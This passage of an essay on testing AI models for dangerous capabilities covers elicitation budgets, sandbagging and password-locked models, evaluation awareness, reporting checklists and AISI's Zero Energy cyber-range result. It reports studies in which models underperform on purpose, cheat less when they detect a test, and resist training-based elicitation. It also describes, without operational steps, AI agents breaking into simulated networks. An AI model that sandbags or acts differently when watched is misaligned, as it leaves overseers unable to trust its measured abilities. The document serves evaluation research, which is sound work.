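Testers can also keep improving the set-up until the score levels off. This assumes that no useful improvements remain at that point, but the testers may just not have thought of them. A plateau at zero is especially hard to interpret. A model that can't do one step of a six-step attack scores zero with every budget, and so does a model that can't do any of the six, but someone might soon supply the one step the first model lacks.

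Testers can instead extrapolate from how scores rise with the token budget. If a model solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 30% with 10 million, and each tenfold increase adds the same amount, it should solve 50% with 1 billion. Testers can then estimate what a well-funded attacker would get without spending as much. The estimate assumes that the trend continues and that the attacker uses the same method, since a better scaffold could raise scores at every budget. It also requires scores above zero, so testers may have to give credit for completing part of a task.

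Another remedy is to have independent teams try to elicit the capability. If each team has a 60% chance of revealing a real capability and their failures are independent, an initial 30% chance that the model is capable falls to 15% after one failure, 6% after two and 3% after three. But if the teams read the same papers and use the same scaffold, the second team may add almost nothing. Kaur counts a repeat as independent only if a different operator or random seed starts from the beginning and shares nothing with earlier attempts. Mahran similarly concludes that another evaluator helps only by noticing a difference that the others miss. A team of former attackers may therefore add more than a second team of machine-learning engineers.

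None of this covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so developers also need to retest. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to watching for new elicitation methods and reassessing its evaluations "as needed", but sets no date or event that would require a reassessment. Retesting helps only if testers learn about a new method soon enough and the developer can still respond. After an open release, a developer can't add a filter to the weights people have already downloaded, as it could the same day to its own product, so a model needs stronger evidence before its weights are released.

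### Acting before the question is settled

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it had only a few days of preliminary results and experts' assessments. Without waiting for a definite answer, it moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, restricted network and tool access, strengthened protection of the weights, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever Astra ran as an agent. Constantin puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%.

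Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. If a model is definitely Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August, while the question was still open, the company stopped only part of the work.

OpenAI had stronger evidence by the time it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Waiting for this evidence would have left Astra under weaker controls for 25 more days.

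One case can't show that this policy is right in general. A developer who acts on every such doubt will sometimes take unnecessary precautions. OpenAI's wording gives little further guidance, because no finite set of tests can strictly rule out a capability in any model. OpenAI tied its statement to "strong enough performance", which suggests that the chance of Critical capability had become too high to ignore, but it didn't say how high.

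Kaur gives a rule for choosing such a figure. If deploying an unsafe model would be $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most $1/L$. With $L = 100$, the chance that it is unsafe has to be about 1% or less. If that chance starts at 30%, failing the test that reveals 95% of real capabilities lowers it only to 2%. The test would have to reveal about 98%. With $L = 10$, 2% would be low enough.

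### Is any negative conclusion possible?

One could object that this standard can never be met, because there will always be a prompt or scaffold that nobody has tried. Tests could then show that a model has a dangerous capability, but no developer could ever conclude that a model lacks one.

A failed test can't show that a model would fail under all possible conditions, but a threshold requires only a claim about a bounded set of conditions, whose limits come from the threat model. For example, no test can establish that no one can ever get a model to break into a power plant. But if testers have a good proxy for the plant, they can check the claim that a group with \$20,000, one good programmer and the methods public in November 2026 can't get the model to do so in a month.

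Even a bounded set may contain too many prompts and scaffolds to try one by one, but testers can sample them. If 59 set-ups chosen at random all fail, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 5% of the set-ups in the set work. (This assumes that a set-up that works does so every time.) That may not be low enough, because an attacker can try several as well. Let an attacker try $k$ set-ups at random. For 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of finding one that works, testers need

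$$n = k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58k$$

failures. An attacker who can afford ten set-ups therefore requires about 580 tests, which would cost \$5,800 at \$10 each. A developer can easily afford that.

Neither side searches at random. Skilled testers who can see partial progress and have a model that never refuses should need far fewer than 580 tests. If the attackers are more inventive than the testers, 580 may not be enough. The calculation is most useful as a warning that matching an attacker's effort once provides little assurance.

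The set of possible conditions is hardest to bound when a model acts alone, because it has to include any conditions the model might arrange for itself. A developer can shrink the set by limiting the model's permissions and connections, but the conclusion then depends on those limits working.

Developers can also avoid basing the whole decision on a negative test result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines objections to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a company it calls RobotCorp. One serious objection is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed model a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. Many of the objections would defeat the case if it relied on inability alone, as an earlier case from Google DeepMind did. They matter less here because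 RobotCorp also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar approach. OpenAI now writes safety cases and reviews a model before each new stage of use. During training, when it has the least evidence about how the model behaves, it relies most on sandboxing and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access.

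## What if the model does not try?

A better scaffold or a larger budget helps only if the model is trying to do the task. A model may also fail because it refuses, misunderstands the task, or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). All three can produce a score of zero, but each requires a different change to the test.

A refusal is usually easy to see, but it is evidence about propensity, not ability, so testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that training against refusals may remove only the explicit ones. The model could then give poor answers where it used to decline, and testers who counted only refusals would think they had solved the problem.

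A model that has misunderstood the task is still trying, but to do something else. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models, working as agents, heeded warnings they encountered. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they worked out what the test was for, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Naming the correct or the incorrect objective in the prompt also changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

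That was a test of conduct, but the same kind of mistake can spoil a capability test. A model told to "assess" a practice computer may write a careful security report and never look for the flag. Testers can avoid this by stating the goal and how they will score it. Like METR's correction of spurious failures, this is fair in a misuse test but may be too generous in a test of what a model can do alone, because working out the goal can be part of the ability, as it is in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

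Sandbagging is the hardest of the three to detect. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a question-and-answer test in which the model learns that a high score will lead developers to remove some of its abilities and not deploy it. The released version of o3 (2025) underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before its safety training. If a model that could answer 80% of the questions deliberately failed a random 10.8% of all the questions, it would score about 71%, which testers could easily mistake for the full ability of a slightly weaker model.

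People can also cause sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that a model might underperform on dangerous-capability tests because a human told it to or because it chose to. Small models underperform crudely when told to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that when researchers told Llama-3-8B to underperform on multiple-choice questions, it gave 58% of its answers as option E or F. A tester could spot that pattern without knowing the model's true ability, but a more capable model may not leave one.

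### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

To test whether a hidden ability can be recovered, researchers need models known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training each to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore its performance without the password. They could measure how much of the ability each method recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password. Such models are the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends.

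Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others. But training on a subject where the researchers had not hidden the model's performance did little to recover hidden performance in other subjects.

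Poor demonstrations were less effective. When trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many answers the researchers used. This matters for dangerous capabilities because testers may not have good demonstrations of something that no human expert can do. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions testers can draw from this method.

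If testers can recognise a good answer but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successes. This often worked, but only when the locked model already succeeded occasionally. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and was trained on the best 64. A model that is right one time in ten would produce about 64 correct answers per round, but one that is right one time in 10,000 would probably produce none. Reinforcement learning accordingly did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model.

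Hofstätter and colleagues tested more elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and a second kind designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden abilities of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered those of the second kind. A tester who relied on prompting for the coding task because it had worked on the multiple-choice questions would have wrongly concluded that the second kind couldn't code.

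These are early results from small models, and the hiding was artificial. Natural failures may depend on context in more complicated ways than the simple rule a locked model follows. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one such case from 2022, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The researchers also locked some tiny models from the start of training instead of afterwards, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock.

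### The UK institute's audit

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people could tell which models were hiding capabilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, which did at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training any of the models.

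It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models, whose odd habits looked suspicious in the transcripts. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy the real outputs of a weaker model, which made them hard to tell from models that were simply weak. Mahran's theory of what evaluators can distinguish predicts this difficulty. Probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger as suspicious, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

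In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations. It got two of the five right, still fewer than expected by chance. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task had restored every sandbagger's full performance, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Neither training against refusals nor training on other tasks removed the sandbagging.

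The blue team's poor record matters less when the developer is checking a capability threshold. If one demonstration raises a model's score from 30% to 70%, the model achieves 70% with that much training, and the developer can compare that score with the threshold whether the model was hiding the skill or learned it quickly. Whether the model was deceiving its testers matters a great deal for other decisions, such as whether to trust it with unsupervised work.

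The audit doesn't show that one demonstration will always be enough. It had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. The tasks had clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to elicit than one with a password. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown in experiments that a model can resist some training-based elicitation.

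Other researchers study the internals of sandbagging models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work differently from one model to another and often miss kinds of deception they weren't built to detect. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that a better understanding of the sandbagging mechanism could help bad actors as well as auditors.

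### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models labeled too many transcripts as tests, so a model may also think it is being tested when a real user gives it work.

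If recognition changes what a model does, being tested is itself one of the elicitation conditions. Testers can't remove it, but they can change what the model believes. Let $r_T$ be its success rate when it takes the situation for a test, $r_U$ its rate when it takes it for real use, and $q$ the share of runs in which it thinks it is being tested. The overall rate is then

$$r = q\,r_T + (1-q)\,r_U.$$

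Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time when it treats a run as a possible test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it treats 80% of test runs and 10% of real runs that way, testers will measure a 14% success rate and an attacker will get about 46%, even if the prompt, tools and budget are identical. The testers' claim that the model succeeds 14% of the time "under these conditions" would be true only if those conditions include how often the model treats a run as a possible test.

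The size of the effect depends on the model and the behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, then added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. For the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the objective the model inferred mattered, but saying that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference.

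Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. All six of those models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse on the safety test than in comparable real use. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

OpenAI drew on this study in December. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of measuring whether OpenAI's models behave as intended: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated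 tools return inconsistent answers. Last year's and this year's results on the same realistic test are therefore not quite comparable.

OpenAI's post is about alignment, which is closer to propensity than to capability, and there is less evidence about capability tests. OpenAI found that during part of o3's training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of hard engineering work, that share stayed at zero. But on both kinds of test, the model increasingly reasoned about how it was being graded. Such reasoning could raise a capability score if it leads the model to exploit the grading, or lower it if the model expects a high score to have bad consequences.

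Tests of dangerous capabilities are probably hard to disguise, because the request itself suggests to the model that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes building safety tests from real users' conversations. Developers can make realistic tests of everyday coding this way, but they have few genuine conversations in which somebody plans to release a nerve agent.

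Testers who suspect that a model's awareness of being tested lowered its score rarely have proof. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, notes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and the model did slightly worse on some biology tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says this raises a worry about sandbagging, though more as a general concern than because of these scores. The drop has many other possible explanations, and OpenAI still classified the model as High in biology.

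### Is an ability there if nobody can bring it out?

Suppose testers have turned off the safeguards, clarified the task and trained the model further, and the model still fails. It might have an ability that none of their methods brings out. People disagree about whether that claim is meaningful.

Greenblatt and colleagues think it is. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating single French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. If a suitable prompt exists but the testers don't know it, the capability is hidden from them. The password-locked models are good evidence for this view. An auditor who tried every method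 they knew and concluded that one of these models couldn't write code would be wrong, because it can write code when given the password.

The opposing view is that the claim is untestable. If no method brings the ability out, saying the model has it predicts nothing, and one could say the same of any model. The password doesn't answer this objection, because it is a method, and the model's makers have it. Accusations of sandbagging face a similar difficulty. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that researchers measure sandbagging relative to a capability that may be unknown. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* avoids this by defining sandbagging as the suppression of *demonstrated* capability, but that definition excludes hiding a skill the model has never shown.

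Much of the disagreement depends on whether "no method" means that none exists or that nobody has found one. Suppose the researchers lose the password to a locked model, and every method they know gives the same results on it as on a second model that is just as weak but has nothing hidden in it. The models still differ, because some piece of text would make the first one write good code, and somebody may come across it. The claim that such text exists is about a condition nobody has tried, and it could turn out to be true. But if no text, tool or modest amount of training would ever make a difference, it is hard to see what the hidden ability could consist of, or why a safety tester should care about it.

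The claim is easier to test if it specifies how small a change to the prompt or weights would reveal the ability. Jang and colleagues suggest that a model has a latent capability if it succeeds on a similar prompt, or if a copy with slightly altered weights succeeds on the same one. They offer these as heuristics and invite better ones. Under their definition, a model that writes attack code after a little training, but not in response to any reasonable prompt, has a latent capability. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately exclude this case from their definition of a capability. The broader definition is better when someone might steal the weights and train the model further.

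Testers can also look for withheld ability without knowing how much there is. In one experiment in *Propensities Please*, the model gets data-analysis questions in two versions, one plain and one with a note that a further correct answer will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. If the model does better on the plain version, it has shown an ability that it withheld on the other. If it underperforms on both, the scores may match, and testers will have no sign that it withheld anything.

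## How should a capability result be reported?

Testers know what their result depends on, because they chose the scaffold and the budget and found a way to get the model to try. Most people who act on the result read only a summary or a news story, which often leaves out these conditions.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how often academic papers leave out conditions. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 were in scope because they tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education.

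A language model read every title and abstract and recorded which models the researchers had tested and what the conclusion was about. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers with usable copies. The two authors coded a sample by hand and used it to correct for the language model's errors in judging conclusions.

| What the paper tells the reader | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The date of the tests | 18.4% of full texts |
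| Whether reasoning was on, if the model had that option | 21.2% of full texts, 2.2% of abstracts |
| Whether the model had tools, if it could use them | 5.6% of full texts |
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% of full texts |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% of full texts |

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, and the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that "AI" fails at it, and a doctor who reads the abstract or the newspaper reasonably believes the claim.

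The missing test dates also weaken one of the audit's own findings, its estimate of how far each tested model was behind the best one available at the time. Where a paper gave no date, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a year's delay. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, it was 3.52. There is a gap on every assumption, but its size depends heavily on the test date, which most papers omitted.

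The audit has other limits. Its search caught an estimated 60% of the relevant papers, and it obtained usable full text for only a quarter of those in scope. An unreported setting also doesn't make a result wrong, since the researchers may have chosen it well. Most importantly, the audit covers applied academic studies, not dangerous-capability evaluations. People who write the latter usually know that elicitation matters, so the audit's percentages can't be applied to safety tests.

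### Two checklists

Safety documents have similar gaps, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) says that developers' reports on new models frequently omit basic details of method. For o3, OpenAI used a published test on laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless they know exactly what changed.

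STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria, written for question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for published tests of existing models in any field. VERSIO-AI adds elicitation settings to older reporting guidelines, and the table compares those settings with STREAM's criteria.

| Condition | VERSIO-AI's elicitation fields | STREAM |
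|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Named | Named |
| Date of the test | Named | No separate criterion |
| Reasoning mode | Named | Part of "elicitation techniques" |
| Tools and scaffold | Named | Part of "elicitation techniques" |
| Prompting and sampling settings | Named | Part of "elicitation techniques" |
| Safeguards in force | Not among them | Named |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Not among them | Named |
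| Results under other conditions | Not among them | Named |
| Inference budget | Not among them | No separate criterion |

VERSIO-AI is easier to check because it names each setting, but its list will go out of date when developers add new settings. STREAM asks for elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", which covers future settings but leaves people to argue about what is sufficient.

For dangerous capabilities, STREAM has the more important additions. It asks which safeguards were active, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. It asks for results under other conditions, which are the best evidence a reader can get about how much the set-up mattered. It also asks which results would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and what would prove the report's conclusions wrong. The token budget should have its own line in both, because results change so much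 with the number of tokens.

There is little public evidence that developers or journals have adopted STREAM or VERSIO-AI. VERSIO-AI is a draft that its authors opened to comment for 60 days. They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it, and funders to make grants conditional on the disclosure it calls for. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies, and wrote STREAM for developers to follow and for outsiders to use in grading them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), an outside assessment, compares three developers' reports with STREAM. Those reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it.

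### Zero Energy, from test to headline

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and did not plant a route for attackers to find. AISI had expected no public model to solve the test in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

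Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the set-up and quotes AISI's technical report. Each model started on a machine with standard hacking software, a network connection and no passwords. Its goal was to control the Windows computers in the research part of the network by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. AISI gave the agents only this objective.

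| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

News coverage changed some of these details. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about \$50. The article explains that a typical run took three times as long. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* rightly begins with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it, but then calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", a phrase AISI used for an earlier and easier network, The Last Ones.

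Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the new models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This is probably true, but the evidence is indirect. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

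With its conditions restored, the headline becomes a claim like this:

> AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November 2026. The model recovered the research administrator's password hash in 12 of 12 runs on one simulated company network. The model had hacking tools but no passwords, internet access or human help, and its cyber safeguards were off. The median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost \$168. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was responding to alarms. Some Windows protections were off, the software lacked recent patches, and a fault in a router let the model reach internal servers from its starting machine.

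This is still incomplete. It gives the number of tokens a typical run used, but to repeat the test, another laboratory would also need to know the most tokens AISI would have allowed and the details of the scaffold.

If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs mean, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra's "completed" runs exclude one that an infrastructure problem cut short. Counting that run as a failure would make the score 11 of 12.

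A report should describe Sol's failure in as much detail as Astra's success. Neither Help Net Security nor Diario TI reports how many attempts Sol made or what its budget was. If Sol failed twice, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate would be 78%, but if it failed twelve times, the limit would be about 22%.

### What AISI did not test

Several conditions differed from those a real attacker would face. The table gives the direction in which each would probably change the success rate.

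| Untested condition | Probable effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | Down | The public version should refuse or be blocked, though someone with the weights could remove the safeguards |
| People or AI systems responding to alarms | Down | A typical run lasted 15 hours, which gives them time to act |
| Credential Guard on and patches up to date | Down | Credential Guard is a Windows feature that makes stored login secrets harder to steal, and patches close known flaws |
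| Router fault fixed | Down | The model would first have to break into the outward-facing computers |
| Internet access | Up | The model could look up techniques and download tools |
| Better scaffold, larger budget or human guidance | Up | AISI says that all three could improve the results |
| A larger network with cloud services, real users and old systems | Unclear | There would be more weaknesses to find, but also systems that the test left out |
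| Another goal, such as stealing files unnoticed | Unclear | AISI set one narrow objective |

AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is right about the models' skill, since a better set-up could only reveal more of it. But a company with a good security team can't treat 12 out of 12 as the minimum to expect from an attacker, because four of the conditions in the table would make the attack harder.

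Conditions that help the attacker can't raise a score that is already perfect. Any benefit would appear only as cheaper or faster runs, or as success on a harder network. So AISI would learn more from testing a better scaffold on the next version of Zero Energy than on this one.

The most important omission is probably the defenders. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on short challenges in attacking networks but only 52% on challenges in evading detection, where Sol had scored 51%. So GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol at getting into Zero Energy, but perhaps no better at staying hidden. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that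 the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every completed run. These findings can both be true because the targets differed. AISI's had a faulty router and some protections switched off, and the budgets and scaffolds may have differed too. If the findings are reported without these conditions, they contradict each other, and a reader who knows only that both targets were "hardened" can't tell which result applies to a given company.

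### A template

A report that avoids these problems can be short. It needs five parts.

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model version, the outcome, the tasks, and the number of successes and runs |
| Conditions | The date, prompts, scaffold, tools and fine-tuning; the budget allowed and the budget used; human help; safeguards; and how the testers checked all this |
| Untested conditions | Whatever the people in the threat model could change, and every known difference between the test and the real target |
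| Expected effect | Up, down or unclear for each untested condition, with a reason and, if possible, a size |
| Retest | The events that would make the result out of date, and a latest date |

The report should describe how the testers checked the conditions, since testers can be mistaken about their own set-up, as AISI was when its review missed the router fault.

A capability result can become misleading within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. It also proposes regular deep reviews, with extra ones after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

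The first event has already happened for Zero Energy, because AISI knows about the router fault. It plans to improve the network's isolation and to test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network. Other events that should lead to a retest include a much better public scaffold, much cheaper tokens, and the release of a comparable model's weights. Haigh expects open-weight models as capable as Astra during 2027. Anyone could then run such a model with its safeguards removed, so this condition would become ordinary, though it now looks the most artificial.

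### Objections to fuller reporting

A detailed account of how testers got a model to attack a network could help someone else do the same. This is a good reason to withhold prompts, scaffold code and training data for the most dangerous tests. It is a poor reason to withhold the number of runs, the date, the safeguards in force or the total budget, which tell an attacker very little about how to proceed. (They may tell an attacker that it is worth trying. A price of \$168 certainly might, but the companies at risk need to know it too.)

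McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer omit sensitive details from its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public then learns that somebody competent has seen the method, but still can't judge the method directly.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a scaffold that doubles a model's score may be part of a product. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should remain confidential, but propose giving outside auditors secure access to them. For example, a few members of the audit team could read documents at the company under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Companies already share secrets on similar terms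 with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire to attack their systems.

This reply is convincing only if the auditors are independent and can check what they are told. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say the top two aren't feasible yet. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues also want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Until those exist, confidential disclosure is better than none, but outsiders should trust it less than a method they can read.

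Another objection is that a page of conditions is no use to decision-makers. A minister or chief executive has to approve a release or stop it, and a long list of caveats can give them an excuse to ignore a bad result. Evaluators can partly address this by putting the claim first and stating whether each caveat suggests that the result overstates or understates the capability. The main conditions can fit in a headline, such as "AI breaks into simulated company network with no defenders on duty, for \$168".

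The same report can also support one decision but not another. The NCSC says British companies should redo risk analyses from 2025, and the result, even with all its caveats, supports that advice. But it gives a company no grounds to assume that an AI attacker would get past its security team, because the test didn't include one.

It can be difficult to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers think their findings support the conclusion that both Astra models qualify. The disabled safeguards don't count against that conclusion, since the threshold assumes an unprotected model.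 But OpenAI's definition doesn't say whether a target without a security team is hardened, and a reader who thinks it isn't could conclude from the same report that the models don't qualify.
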